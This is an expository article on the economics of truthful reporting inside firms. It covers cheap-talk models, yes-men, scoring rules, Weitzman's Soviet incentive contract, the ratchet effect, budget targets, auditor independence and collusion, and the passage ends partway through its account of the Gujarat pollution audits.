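# Rewarding Accurate Reports Inside Firms: Independent Evaluators, Internal Prediction Markets and Related Designs

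## Why reports inside firms are distorted

People inside firms often know that a project is late or a forecast is padded, and have good reasons to keep quiet. Incentives for accurate reporting are the pay, promotion and oversight arrangements that make it worthwhile for people in an organization to tell decision-makers what they actually think. To address this problem, economists have proposed bonuses for accurate forecasts, evaluators who do not depend on the people they judge, markets in which employees bet on their own firm's deadlines, and payment rules for opinions that nobody can ever check, among other arrangements. The subject belongs partly to the economics of organizations and partly to mechanism design, the part of economic theory that starts from a wanted result and works back to the rules that would produce it.

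Suppose the lead of a product team has watched the work closely and privately thinks it has a 20% chance of shipping on time. Most of her team would say the same. Her director asks her how the project is going because he has to decide whether to book the advertising and promise customers the launch date. She will keep her budget and reputation for another quarter if he thinks the project is on track, but may lose both if he thinks the chance is 20%, so she has a reason to sound more optimistic than she is.

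The lead's answer is a report, meaning any assessment that one person passes to another who will act on it, such as a forecast, rating, audit or appraisal. The 20% is private information because she has it and the director cannot look it up. Her outside stake is whatever she gains or loses from how he receives the report, apart from any reward for its accuracy. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns reports into consequences. These rules determine whom the firm asks, what it does with the answers, and whom it pays or promotes afterwards. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each person does best by telling the truth. The usual mechanism for the launch question is a status meeting, where the lead does better by sounding confident.

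### Talk that costs nothing

How much a director can learn from a subordinate's report depends on how far apart their wishes are. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) is the standard economic model of this. In it, a sender knows something that matters to a decision the receiver will make. The sender's messages are cheap talk, meaning that nobody can verify them and they affect either party only through what the receiver then does.

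The lead has a true estimate *t*, and the director initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. He then plans on a number *a*. He wants *a* to equal *t*, so his loss is (*a* − *t*)². She wants him to plan on a higher number, *t* + *b*, so her loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)². This is the leading example in Sobel's slides *Cheap Talk* (2007), and the bias *b* measures the outside stake. With *b* = 0.1, a lead who believes 20% would like the director to plan on 30%.

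Suppose a project lead wants her manager to believe 30%. If he took her figure at face value, she would say 30%. Once he learns to subtract ten points, she says 40%, so he subtracts twenty. This continues until every lead reports a figure near the maximum and the manager can no longer learn anything from the exact numbers.

What she can do credibly is say which of a few ranges the truth lies in. Suppose there are two messages, "in trouble" and "on track", with a cut-off at *c*. On hearing "in trouble" the director plans on the middle of the lower range, *c*/2, and on hearing "on track" he plans on (1 + *c*)/2. A lead whose true estimate is exactly *c* has to be indifferent between the two messages, or the cut-off would shift. Her favourite plan, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between his two responses, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*. More ranges work the same way, each one 4*b* wider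 than the range below it, until there is no room for another. For different sizes of bias, the most informative pattern looks like this:

| Bias *b* | Ranges the lead can credibly report | Director's plan when the truth is 20% | Typical error over all projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0–4%, 4–16%, 16–36%, 36–64%, 64–100% | 26% | 8 points |
| 0.10 | 0–30%, 30–100% | 15% | 18 points |
| 0.20 | 0–10%, 10–100% | 55% | 25 points |
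| 0.25 or more | none | 50% | 29 points |

(The error is the root mean square; 29 points is what the director would get by asking nobody.)

Bad news comes through in finer detail than good news because the lead would rather not give it. Suppose she sees that *t* is 20%. At *b* = 0.1 she admits to trouble, and the director overcorrects and plans on 15%. At *b* = 0.2 she says "on track", as nine in ten leads do, and he plans on 55%. That is the correct average for leads who say "on track", but it is far too high for this project. According to Sobel's slides, before the lead learns *t*, both parties expect to do better with more ranges and with a smaller bias. She would therefore agree to an honest reporting rule at the start of the project, but would want out of it once she had seen the 20%.

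The result depends on the lead and the director sharing some interests. A lead who wants the highest possible number whatever the truth would send the same message in every case, and the director would learn nothing. The result also depends on the director being unable to verify what leads say. If leads can prove good news, say with passing test results, the one with the best news will do so, the one with the next best will follow to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on, until the director can infer that a lead who offers no proof has the worst news.

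People in laboratory experiments lie somewhat less than the theory predicts. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiments on biased advice, most subjects had a limited aversion to lying. They conclude that telling decision-makers about an adviser's incentives can improve communication but does not necessarily make the advice unbiased.

Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025), in *Project selection with biased advice*, tested something closer to a budget meeting. Each of *n* managers privately learns whether their own project is of high value *h* or low value *l*, and recommends it or doesn't. The chief funds one project, or funds none and waits for a fresh batch. A manager whose project loses gets nothing, and yet honesty can still pay, since funding a poor project today uses up the money for a good one tomorrow. Work through the payoffs, with *r* the chance that a project is poor, and honesty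 by everyone is stable when

*r*ⁿ⁻¹ · *h* ≥ *l* · (1 + *r* + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹).

With *r* = 0.8, a good project has to be worth at least 2.25 times as much as a poor one when there are two managers, and almost 5.8 times as much when there are four, because a manager who holds back is then much more likely to lose the money to a rival. As predicted, subjects told the truth more often when good projects were rarer, poor ones paid less and there were fewer competitors, though their response was perhaps weaker than the theory implies. Truth-telling declined when they repeated the task with new partners, which is discouraging for any firm that hopes to rely on its employees' natural honesty.

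### Agreeing with the boss

If the director tries to reward good judgement, he will never find out who was right on some questions, or will find out years too late. He may not learn whether the design was sound, or whether a feature he cancelled would have sold. On such questions he can only compare the lead's answer with his own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that the incentives a firm needs to get people to work then also make them want to conform.

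In *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson explains why an employee might report what her boss already believes. The employee can study a question, and the harder she works, the less noise there is in her estimate. The boss has a noisier estimate of his own, and to get her to work, he pays her more the closer her answer comes to his. If she has no idea what he thinks, her best guess at his estimate is her best estimate of the truth, so she studies hard and reports honestly. But if she overhears him say "I'd put it at 70%", the best-paid answer becomes 70%, whatever her own evidence. The pay scheme also gives her a reason to spend time finding out what he thinks.

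Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether so that employees report honestly, even though they then have less reason to put effort into their reports. Employees' desire to conform also leads firms to make decisions more centrally.

In Prendergast's model, a boss should hide his opinion until the last moment and stop his staff from comparing notes, but Hanson argues that real bosses of yes-men tend to make their views plain. He suggests this is because bosses have bosses, who also judge them by comparing their opinions with those of others. A manager whose subordinates all disagree with him looks foolish, so he has good reason to tell them what he thinks. Hanson offers no data for this, but Prendergast and Topel (1993) reach a related conclusion by theory in *Favoritism in Organizations*. They argue that monitoring supervisors' decisions to prevent favouritism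 also creates yes-men, so firms fall back on bureaucratic rules and on pay that depends less on performance.

Reports can be distorted even when the boss has no settled opinion. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), an adviser who knows the merits of several projects tilts the recommendation towards the one that looks better on its face, because the boss might otherwise reject them all. The adviser sometimes does this even when a different project would be better for both of them.

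### Effort spent on the decision-maker

The lead can use her working time, as well as her words, to influence the director. She can rehearse the demonstration, win over the director's deputy, and build first the parts of the product that show well. Milgrom and Roberts (1988) call these influence activities, meaning effort used to sway a decision-maker that could have gone into the organization's work. They treat such behavior as rational. The people who have valuable information also have a personal stake in the decision, so they shape what they find out and what they pass on.

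Milgrom and Roberts argue in their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990) that a director cannot keep a promise to ignore all lobbying. Suppose a firm announces that it will promote whoever is most productive. When the job opens, someone else may have better training and credentials for it, and the firm will want to promote that person. Employees expect this and spend their time polishing their credentials. The promise fails because the firm keeps the right to act on useful information when it turns up, which no firm wants to give up.

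Milgrom and Roberts identify three kinds of losses. The first is wasted time, and the second is bad decisions based on slanted information. A decision-maker who knows exactly what an informant wants can sometimes undo the slant, as the director does in the cheap talk model, but that model assumes he knows the value of *b*. Milgrom and Roberts contrast this with the US Congress deciding on military spending. Congress knows that the services have reasons to distort, but it cannot separate rivalry, career ambition and real concern for national security. The third loss comes from the defences against distortion, since a firm that restricts who may speak to the decision-maker loses what the excluded people know.

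The remedies listed in the 1988 paper are limits on access and participation, decision criteria that favour people who do well at productive work, and direct financial incentives. The paper finds that an efficient organization turns to financial incentives last. This is a reason not to start with bonuses, although the incentives in question steer effort in general and do not reward accurate reports. The chapter adds another remedy, which is to make employees nearly indifferent to what the firm decides. Its example is the Japanese firm of the time, with lifetime employment for key decision-makers, small pay gaps within an age group and promotion largely by seniority. Employees there could take a large part in decisions because they had little to gain by slanting them. The drawback is that less qualified people end up in some key jobs.

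### News about oneself

A 20% estimate also says something about the lead. If the date was never realistic, why did she agree to it?

*Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) models a manager who would be embarrassed to change course. The manager picks one of two projects. Talented managers are more likely to foresee which one circumstances will favour, but nobody, including the manager, knows for certain who is talented. Partway through, the manager privately learns which project was the right one. If it was the other one, switching is worth the cost to the business. But only a manager who lacked foresight ever needs to switch, so switching suggests a lack of talent.

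Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Say half of all managers are talented, that the talented foresee the right project 80% of the time and the rest 40%, and that a manager who foresees nothing tosses a coin. If everyone who picked wrongly switched, an observer who saw a switch would cut the odds that the manager is talented from 50% to 25%, while a manager who stayed put would rise to 56%. Future employers pay for reputation, so the manager may press on with the wrong project. Kanodia and colleagues find that the error disappears if everyone can see what the manager sees. (Psychologists had explained the same stubbornness by people's reluctance to waste what they have already spent. The two accounts are compatible.)

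*Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) shows that checking reports against events generally does not cure this. It models an expert who cares only about appearing able, and whom the evaluator judges after seeing both the advice and what actually happened. In the main case analysed, the expert can still send at most two distinct messages, which convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. When the evidence alone is no guide to ability, the expert shades the report towards what everyone already believed, because able people tend to have strong information and a reading far from the common belief looks like weak information. If people in the firm think launches like this one usually succeed, a lead who privately puts the chance at 20% will report a higher figure, even though the launch date will settle the matter in public. A reputation for accuracy is therefore a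 poor substitute for a proper scoring rule, which is a payment designed to draw out the expert's true estimate.

A colleague's report can also be distorted if the colleague wants the same promotion. Baliga and Sjöström (2001), in *Optimal design of peer review and self-assessment schemes*, study an inventor and a peer who both know whether a project looks promising. How each would lie depends on who is ahead. An inventor who is behind exaggerates the project's promise, having little to lose, and the peer criticizes it. An inventor who is ahead plays down a good idea for fear of a visible failure, and the peer praises bad ideas, hoping they will fail.

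Economists can limit their search for a remedy to incentive compatible mechanisms, which are rules under which everyone does best by telling the truth. By the revelation principle, such rules can achieve whatever any other rules can, provided the firm can commit itself to them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the firm could get honest answers by asking both the inventor and the reviewer and, when they disagree, promoting the one whose report the outcome bears out. But that sometimes means promoting the weaker candidate, and everyone can see that the firm would back out. If the firm can't make such promises, the best scheme is to let the inventor decide alone. When the inventor is behind the reviewer for promotion, this scheme is best because the firm finds out about exaggeration when a project fails, but can't find out that a review was unfair if it stopped the project from being tried.

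A manager's kindness toward employees can also distort reports. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, cite survey evidence that managers put 60 to 70% of staff in the top two of five rating categories. Their explanation assumes only that a manager wants to be accurate, is unsure how well someone performed, and minds underrating them more than overrating them. In their worked example, the average employee scores 50 and the manager minds an undeserved low rating six times as much as an undeserved high one. Two employees whose performance looks like 60 and 40 then get ratings of about 61.5 and 48.7. The weaker employee gains far more, and a director who reads the ratings would conclude that both are roughly average or better.

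### Not knowing, not telling, not being heard

All of this assumes that somebody has arrived at the 20% estimate, but often nobody has. One engineer knows that a supplier is slipping and a tester knows how many faults are still open, but neither has put the two facts together. Paying the lead to be candid doesn't help in that case unless it also gives her a reason to find out what they know. Markets and other ways of pooling opinions are mainly meant to address this problem.

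In the models above, reports are distorted because someone who knows the figure gains by keeping it vague. Paying for accuracy and using independent evaluators are meant for that case.

A director may also receive an honest estimate of 20% and keep booking the advertising. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models groups whose members choose how to interpret and remember public signals about their prospects, so that denial becomes collective. Better reports do not help those senior managers who would rather not have them.

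A designer can make the lead's reports more truthful by changing what she gains from the director's confidence or what she loses from his errors. Suppose she gains *g* for each point of confidence he has in her project, and loses *k* times the squared error when he plans on the wrong number. Her payoff is *g*·*a* − *k*(*a* − *t*)², which is highest when he plans on *t* + *g*/(2*k*), so the bias *b* in the cheap talk model is *g*/(2*k*). Doubling *k* or halving *g* cuts *b* from 0.2 to 0.1, which in the table above is enough to change the report of the lead at 20% from "on track" to "in trouble".

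One way to reduce distortion is to raise the reward for accuracy. A payment tied to the stated number can do more than a larger *k*, because what the lead says then affects her pay directly, but her budget and career are usually worth more to her than a forecasting bonus. A second is to remove the outside stake, either by keeping people whom the report might embarrass from choosing the reporter or controlling the reporter's pay and prospects, or by making the lead's own position depend less on looking on track. A third is to use reports from people whose *g* is close to zero, such as a tester from another division, an outside auditor, or an engineer with no interest in who gets the next promotion. They tend to know less about the project than the lead does, and learning about it takes time that someone has to pay for.

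## Paying one person for an accurate forecast

On the launch date, everyone will know whether the product shipped. The firm can then compare the lead's stated probability with the outcome and pay her by a formula it announced in advance. Such a formula is called a scoring rule.

The simplest formula encourages the lead to exaggerate. Suppose the firm pays her $1,000 multiplied by the probability she gave to whatever happened, a rule that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses as an example. If she believes the chance of an on-time launch is 20% and says so, she gets $200 for an on-time launch and $800 for a late one, which is $680 on average. If she says 0% instead, she gets nothing for an on-time launch and $1,000 for a late one, which is $800 on average. Anyone who thinks the chance is less than 50% does best by saying 0%, and anyone who thinks it is more than 50% does best by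 saying 100%.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster with no outside stake expects to earn most by stating her true probability, and strictly proper if every other answer earns less. The best known is the quadratic or Brier rule, which pays

*b* · [1 − (*r* − *x*)²],

where *r* is the reported probability, *x* is 1 if the product ships on time and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is a sum of money that sets the scale. (In the cheap talk model *b* stood for the lead's bias.)

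If she believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, she expects a squared error of *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*². This expands to *r*² − 2*pr* + *p*, which equals (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The last term doesn't depend on her report, so her expected pay is highest when *r* = *p*, which makes the rule proper.

The proof also shows that reporting *r* when the lead believes *p* costs the lead an expected *b*(*r* − *p*)². With *b* = $1,000, that is $10 for a report 10 points off and $40 for one 20 points off.

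The logarithmic rule pays a constant plus *a* times the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Her expected pay changes with her report at the rate *a*[*p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)], which is zero only at *r* = *p*, so this rule is proper too. If she reports 0% and the product ships, she loses at most *b* under the quadratic rule, but her loss under the logarithmic rule has no limit. Robin Hanson's market maker for prediction markets uses the logarithmic rule.

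### When the forecaster has an outside stake

Now suppose that the lead also gains *k* dollars for each unit of probability she reports. If *k* is $400, each extra percentage point is worth $4 to her, in budget or reputation. She wants the report that maximizes *kr* − *b*(*r* − *p*)². This has the same form as her earlier trade-off between the director's confidence and his errors, so her best report is

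*r* = *p* + *k*/(2*b*).

With *p* = 0.2 and *b* = $1,000, she reports 0.4.

| Report | Pay if on time | Pay if late | Expected pay | Expected pay plus outside stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $800 | $800 |
| 20% | $360 | $960 | $840 | $920 |
| 40% | $640 | $840 | $800 | $960 |
| 50% | $750 | $750 | $750 | $950 |
| 90% | $990 | $190 | $350 | $710 |

To cut the distortion from 20 points to two, the firm would have to raise *b* to $10,000. An honest lead would then expect $8,400 for a single forecast. The firm could reduce her salary by a fixed sum in return, but her pay would still vary by $6,000 depending on the launch. The distortion depends only on the ratio of *k* to *b*, so the firm could get the same result by leaving *b* at $1,000 and cutting *k* to $40. It might do that by committing to her budget before it asks for the forecast. The firm would then have less freedom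 to move money later, but it may well prefer that to paying the larger bonus.

If the director knows *k*, he can subtract 20 points from whatever she reports. Paying her for accuracy limits her exaggeration, because each further point lowers her expected pay by more than the last. But every lead who believes 80% or more will report 100%, so he can't tell those leads apart, and in practice *k* differs between leads and nobody discloses it.

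The stake may also depend on a single decision. Suppose the director keeps the launch slot for any project forecast at 50% or above. Raising her forecast from 20% to 50% costs the lead an expected $90, so she will do it if the slot is worth more than $90 to her.

Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes cancelling the expert's stake in the decision. The firm pays her the usual score and deducts whatever she gained from the decision her report led to. In the lead's case, it would deduct $4 for every point she reports. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honesty best for such an expert only if it has this form, a proper score minus the decision's value to her, so the firm has to know that value. If it knows the value to within $10 and errs in the same direction throughout, she can gain at most $10 by lying, but with *b* = $1,000 that is still enough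 to move her report by up to 10 points. The temptation to lie is strongest near the point at which the director would switch decisions, where a lie does less harm because he is nearly indifferent between them.

When the designer knows only an upper limit on the experts' stakes, no finite budget guarantees an undistorted decision. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) proves this for every combination of payment rule and decision rule. The unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the total stakes divided by the budget, so *k*/(2*b*) is not specific to the quadratic rule. When the decision follows the average of several forecasts, the error also shrinks as the number of forecasters rises, if their total stakes stay the same. But the same budget then gives each forecaster less reason to work on the forecast.

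### Risk and effort

The table above shows another problem with a large *b*. A lead who says 20% will get either $360 or $960, while one who says 50% will get $750 whatever happens. A sufficiently cautious person prefers the certain $750. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) uses the same comparison to show that the quadratic rule is not proper for people who dislike risk. Such people move their reports towards 50%. If a lead thinks the launch is unlikely, this raises her report, as her outside stake already does.

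Suppose a lead has the exponential utility function that Liu and Saona work with, and would accept $3,800 in place of a coin toss for $10,000. Without an outside stake, she reports 21% when *b* is $1,000 and 28% when *b* is $10,000. With the $400 stake, she reports 40% under the smaller bonus and 29% under the larger one. A risk-neutral lead with the same stake would report 22% under the larger bonus. With the stake, multiplying the bonus by ten removes a little over half of the distortion.

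If the firm knew her attitude to risk, it could adjust the payments to match. Otherwise it can pay in lottery chances, so that a better score raises her probability of winning one fixed prize. Since there are then only two possible amounts, her dislike of risk no longer affects her report. However, as *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out, the method assumes that she values the prize equally whichever way the event turns out, which is probably not true of a project lead. If the prize were worth twice as much to her in a quarter when the launch had slipped, she would report 11%, using the forecast as insurance against a delay.

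The firm could also ask only which outcome is more likely. In Liu and Saona's model, the only fixed payments that keep people honest at every level of risk aversion are a flat fee and a set reward for naming the likelier outcome, apart from some special cases for people who claim certainty. The lead would truthfully say "late", but the director would not learn whether she put the chance of being on time at 20% or 45%.

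A payment that makes honest reporting the best choice may still be too small to make gathering information worthwhile. Suppose that half of all launches succeed, and that after a day of talking to engineers and testers the lead would believe either 20% or 80%. If she skips the day's work, she reports 50% and gets $750. If she does it, she expects $840, so the work earns her $90. A different rule could pay $1,000 if her report is on the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise. She would then expect $500 without the work and $800 with it, so the work would earn her $300 with the same maximum payment. Rules of this kind give the strongest incentive to gather information when payments have a fixed ceiling and the forecaster doesn't mind risk. But every report below 50% pays the same, so she has no particular reason to say 20%.

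The largest field test of paying for accuracy suggests that modest payments affect forecasters' bias more than their knowledge. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) surveyed 6,594 US firms in ten waves over five years, working with a payments company whose records showed each firm's actual sales. Respondents, nearly all of them founders or chief executives, forecast their next quarter's revenue through that company and won a reward if they came within 10%. Only 18% of forecasts were that close, and the average forecast was 16% too high.

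In three of the waves, Bloom and colleagues randomized the reward between $0 and $400. At $400 the average optimism fell by about three quarters, but each extra $100 raised the share of winning forecasts by only 0.9 percentage points. Showing owners a dashboard of their own recent sales raised it by about 2 points, roughly the effect of another $200. None of these gains lasted into later waves. Most owners' errors were particular to them, and money didn't fix those errors. The all-or-nothing reward is also not a proper scoring rule, since it pays owners to name the 20-point band they think likeliest, not the average outcome they expect. These owners also had no boss to impress with their survey answers, so the results don't show how well the same sums would offset a project lead's career concerns.

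### Letting the manager name the target

A scoring rule can give a forecaster who also does the work a reason to do it badly. After forecasting a 20% chance of an on-time launch, the lead earns $600 more if the launch slips. A bonus that rewards output as well as accuracy avoids this problem, and Soviet planners adopted one in 1971.

Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out its logic. Under the older system, an enterprise earned a bonus for meeting a quota, so its manager tried to convince the planners that he could produce very little. Under the new one the planners proposed a tentative target *T*₀ with a bonus *B*₀, and the manager then named his own target *T*. Once he had produced an amount *y*, his bonus was

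*B*₀ + *β*(*T* − *T*₀) + *α*(*y* − *T*) if he met the target, and

*B*₀ + *β*(*T* − *T*₀) − *γ*(*T* − *y*) if he fell short,

with *α* < *β* < *γ*. Each unit he promised and delivered earned *β*. A unit he delivered without having promised it earned only *α*, and each unit of shortfall cost him *γ*.

If the coefficients are 1, 2 and 3 roubles, the formula reduces to a constant plus 2*y* − |*y* − *T*|. The manager gets two roubles for every unit produced and loses one for every unit by which output differs from his target, so he always gains by producing more and by forecasting more accurately.

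When he is unsure what he can produce, consider what happens if he raises his target by one unit. If output turns out to be at least that high, he gains *β* − *α*. If it falls short, he loses *γ* − *β*. Let *F* be the probability of falling short. He should keep raising the target until (1 − *F*)(*β* − *α*) = *F*(*γ* − *β*), which gives

*F* = (*β* − *α*)/(*γ* − *α*).

If the coefficients *α*, *β* and *γ* are 1, 2 and 3, the manager does best to name his median output, which he has an even chance of reaching. If he thinks that any output between 80 and 120 is equally likely, he says 100. With coefficients of 1, 2 and 6 he says 88, a target he expects to meet four times in five, which would suit a factory whose customers can't cope with a shortfall. Weitzman recommended setting *β* by the value of a unit that others can plan on, *α* by the value of an unexpected one, and *γ* by the cost of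 an unexpected shortfall.

The lead could have a contract of this kind for her delivery date, with days saved in place of output. She would then name a date she had an even chance of meeting, which is later than the official one. A risk-averse manager names a more cautious target than the formula gives. A manager who can make up a missing unit for less than *γ* will do so, so making the forecast helps it come true.

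### The ratchet

The planners, however, set next year's tentative target partly on the basis of this year's results. A manager who names an ambitious target and meets it shows them what he can do, so they give him a higher *T*₀ the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

A small ratchet effect is enough to ruin the scheme. Suppose that for every extra unit the manager promises, the planners raise next year's *T*₀ by a fraction *λ* of a unit, which cuts his bonus next year by *λβ*. He now sets his target so that *F*, the probability of falling short, equals (*β*(1 − *λ*) − *α*)/(*γ* − *α*). With *α* = 1, *β* = 2, *γ* = 3 and *λ* = ¼, he no longer names his median but a target that he expects to beat three times in four. At *λ* = ½, he names the least he could possibly produce. If the higher target persists for several years, an even smaller *λ* has the same effect.

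Weitzman knew this, but left it out of his formal analysis because it was so messy. The reform was meant to limit the problem by fixing the coefficients and tentative targets for five years at a time, though he noted that the authorities had tinkered with earlier schemes. Snowberger began the two-period analysis in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1977). In lecture slides on Weitzman's model, Grigoriadis concludes that counter-planning failed in practice because of the ratchet, and treats the ratchet as a general problem of commitment, because the planner can't credibly promise to ignore what he has learned. A lead who correctly forecasts an early finish faces the same problem if her director shortens the next schedule.

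Such schemes do better in the laboratory, where subjects don't have next year's budget to worry about. In Chow, Cooper and Waller's *Participative Budgeting* (1988), subjects performed a production task and helped set their own budgets, under either a truth-inducing pay scheme or one that rewarded slack, the gap between what someone expects to produce and the budget they agree to. The truth-inducing scheme reduced slack significantly, but only when the superior didn't know what the subordinate could do. When both knew, slack did not differ significantly between the schemes, as one would expect if the truth-inducing scheme works by drawing out private information.

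Sales departments often have the opposite bias, because a high forecast brings in more stock to sell. Scheele (2017), in *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*, studied a drug company whose product managers forecast demand three months ahead. The forecasts for four example products were too high by an average of 16.2% over 48 months. In an internal survey, demand managers who were unhappy with forecast accuracy mostly blamed poor motivation and the wrong incentives, and 30% blamed a lack of skill.

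Penalties for forecast errors can offset such a stake if they are heavier for forecasts that are too high. Suppose sales staff gain *k* for each unit they add to the forecast, and pay *u* for each unit by which they forecast too low and *v* for each unit too high. The reasoning used for Weitzman's formula shows that they report their median only if *v* = *u* + 2*k*. If *v* is no larger than *k*, they inflate without limit. Scheele and her colleagues tested penalties in laboratory experiments in which one player forecast demand and another ordered the stock. Even without penalties, the forecasts carried some information, since people dislike lying. The researchers estimated how strong this dislike was, then chose penalties for a new group and got forecasts close to the truth. According to the University of Cologne's summary, punishing over-forecasts more heavily than under-forecasts worked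 best.

### Keeping forecasts apart from targets

Most firms agree a budget with each manager and pay a bonus for meeting it, rather than using Weitzman's contract. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argues that this makes the budget useless as information. In the typical plan he describes, the bonus starts at about 80% of the target and stops growing at about 120%. The manager therefore argues for a low target, and his superiors expect this and insist on a higher one. At one large beverage company, a sales vice-president forecast low demand so that he could easily beat the figure. The operations staff believed him, and his whole region ran out of the product during the holiday season.

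Once targets are set, they also distort what managers do. Managers at a heavy equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and finished them there at great expense to book the sales in the right quarter.

Jensen proposes linear pay, which rises by the same amount for every unit of performance, with no threshold, jump or cap. A manager then earns the same for a given result whatever the target was, and has no financial reason to lie about the target. Firms can keep budgets, but only for planning. In Weitzman's formula this is the case *α* = *β* = *γ*, where pay does not depend on *T*.

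Jensen's line removes the reason to lie but gives no reason to be accurate, so a manager loses nothing by forecasting carelessly. Weitzman's contract rewards accuracy, but its pay schedule has a kink at the target, and Jensen objects to such kinks. Under coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, a manager just short of his target earns three roubles for each sale he can move forward from next year. If he expects to beat next year's target, that sale would have earned him only one rouble then. A firm whose managers can easily shift sales between periods should probably prefer the line, while one that mainly needs to know in advance what each unit will deliver has more to gain from the contract.

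Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, tested part of Jensen's claim on 158 students who made words from anagrams and reported their own totals. One group earned $0.40 a word, another earned $3.60 for each round with nine words or more, and a third earned $3.60 for finishing in roughly the top 15%. Students with the nine-word target falsely claimed more than two and a half times as many words as students in either other group, and were more likely to cheat the closer they were to nine. This supports Jensen on honesty, though the experiment concerned reports of past work rather than forecasts, and each pay scheme had only one session. It doesn't support his belief that dropping targets could raise productivity by 50 to 100%, since real output was about the same in all three groups. He based that figure largely on one worker's notes, published in 1952, about a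 single machine shop.

A firm can apply the same idea to the product launch by keeping two numbers. The team works towards the official date, and the director uses the lead's separate forecast only to book advertising. This lowers *k* directly without any spending on bonuses. How far *k* falls depends on whether the lead believes that her forecast won't be used in decisions about her budget, so the firm faces the commitment problem that Milgrom and Roberts described. Jensen insists that promotions must not depend on the target either. That is harder to arrange than a bonus formula, because the director who decides on the lead's promotion also reads her forecast.

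## Evaluators whom the evaluated neither choose nor pay

The director could have someone else assess the project instead of relying on the lead's own forecast. But if the lead picks the reviewer and pays the fee from her project's budget, a reviewer who tells the director that the launch has a 20% chance of being on time will probably not get the next job. The reviewer then has an outside stake much like the lead's.

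Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, write that in every audit market they know of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. Credit rating agencies also depend on the issuers whose debt they rate. Efing and Hau (2013), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, studied European securities backed by mortgages and other loans. They found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers who brought them more business, even after the study allowed for many other influences on credit risk. The effect was strongest in the run-up to the subprime crisis and for securities with the worst collateral, whose issuers presumably had the most to lose from an honest rating.

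Evaluation decoupling means preventing the people whose performance a report affects from choosing, paying or influencing whoever makes or judges it. A firm can prevent the first two with a rule, but influence is harder to stop because the person being evaluated and the evaluator can make a secret agreement.

### Side deals

The standard model of such arrangements comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986). It has a principal at the top (here the director), a supervisor in the middle (the reviewer) and an agent at the bottom (the lead), who does the productive work. The supervisor sees something about the agent's work that the principal can't, and reports on it.

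If everyone can see all the payments, the principal can simply pay the supervisor a fixed wage, whatever the report says. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, and the principal can reward the agent as if he had seen the evidence himself.

This stops working once the supervisor and the agent can make hidden transfers. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts and an engineer checks a sample for faults. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived. He would like to cut the worker's pay for every fault the engineer reports, but the worker would then gain by paying the engineer to overlook faults. Cutting the engineer's pay as well doesn't help, because the two do best by reporting whatever earns them the most together and splitting the money. In this extreme case the principal can't get the information at any price, so he wouldn't hire an engineer. He does better if he can eventually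 observe something related to quality, such as customers' complaints, and tie the engineer's pay to that.

In the 1986 version, the supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence, and can hide it but not invent it. The principal can then buy the evidence by paying more for it than the agent would pay to bury it. Suppose the lead would lose *G* if the director saw proof that the launch will slip, and that each dollar she gives up is worth only a fraction *f* to the reviewer. The fraction is less than one because hidden transfers are mostly favours, such as a good word with a future employer, and because neither side can take the other to court for breaking the deal. The reviewer will hand over the proof if the reward *R* for doing so satisfies

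*R* ≥ *f* · *G*.

If the lead values her budget at $10,000 and *f* is one half, the firm has to offer $5,000. It can lower this amount by punishing the lead less for bad news, which reduces *G*. Tirole similarly concludes that the risk of side deals limits how strong incentives can be in organizations generally.

A bounty on bad news can encourage a reviewer to exaggerate problems. The firm can instead have another person repeat some of the reviewer's work, which is called a back-check, and penalize the reviewer for any difference. If the firm back-checks a fraction *q* of reviews and a reviewer caught hiding a problem loses *P*, hiding it brings no expected gain when *q* · *P* ≥ *f* · *G*. With *q* = 20%, the penalty has to be at least five times the value of the side deal, or $25,000 in the example. Losing a single fee is rarely that large a penalty, but losing several years' work might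 be.

Tirole cites some evidence that such alliances exist. The sociologist Michel Crozier found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and that managers had great difficulty getting information from them. Crozier's evidence doesn't show what the foremen got in return, if anything.

### The Gujarat audits

Duflo and colleagues tested a combination of these remedies in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court order has required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits in three different seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the state regulator. The regulator has the formal power to strike off an auditor who files false reports, but plants could shop around for a lenient one. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average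 for an audit. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, which means many auditors can't have been taking them all.

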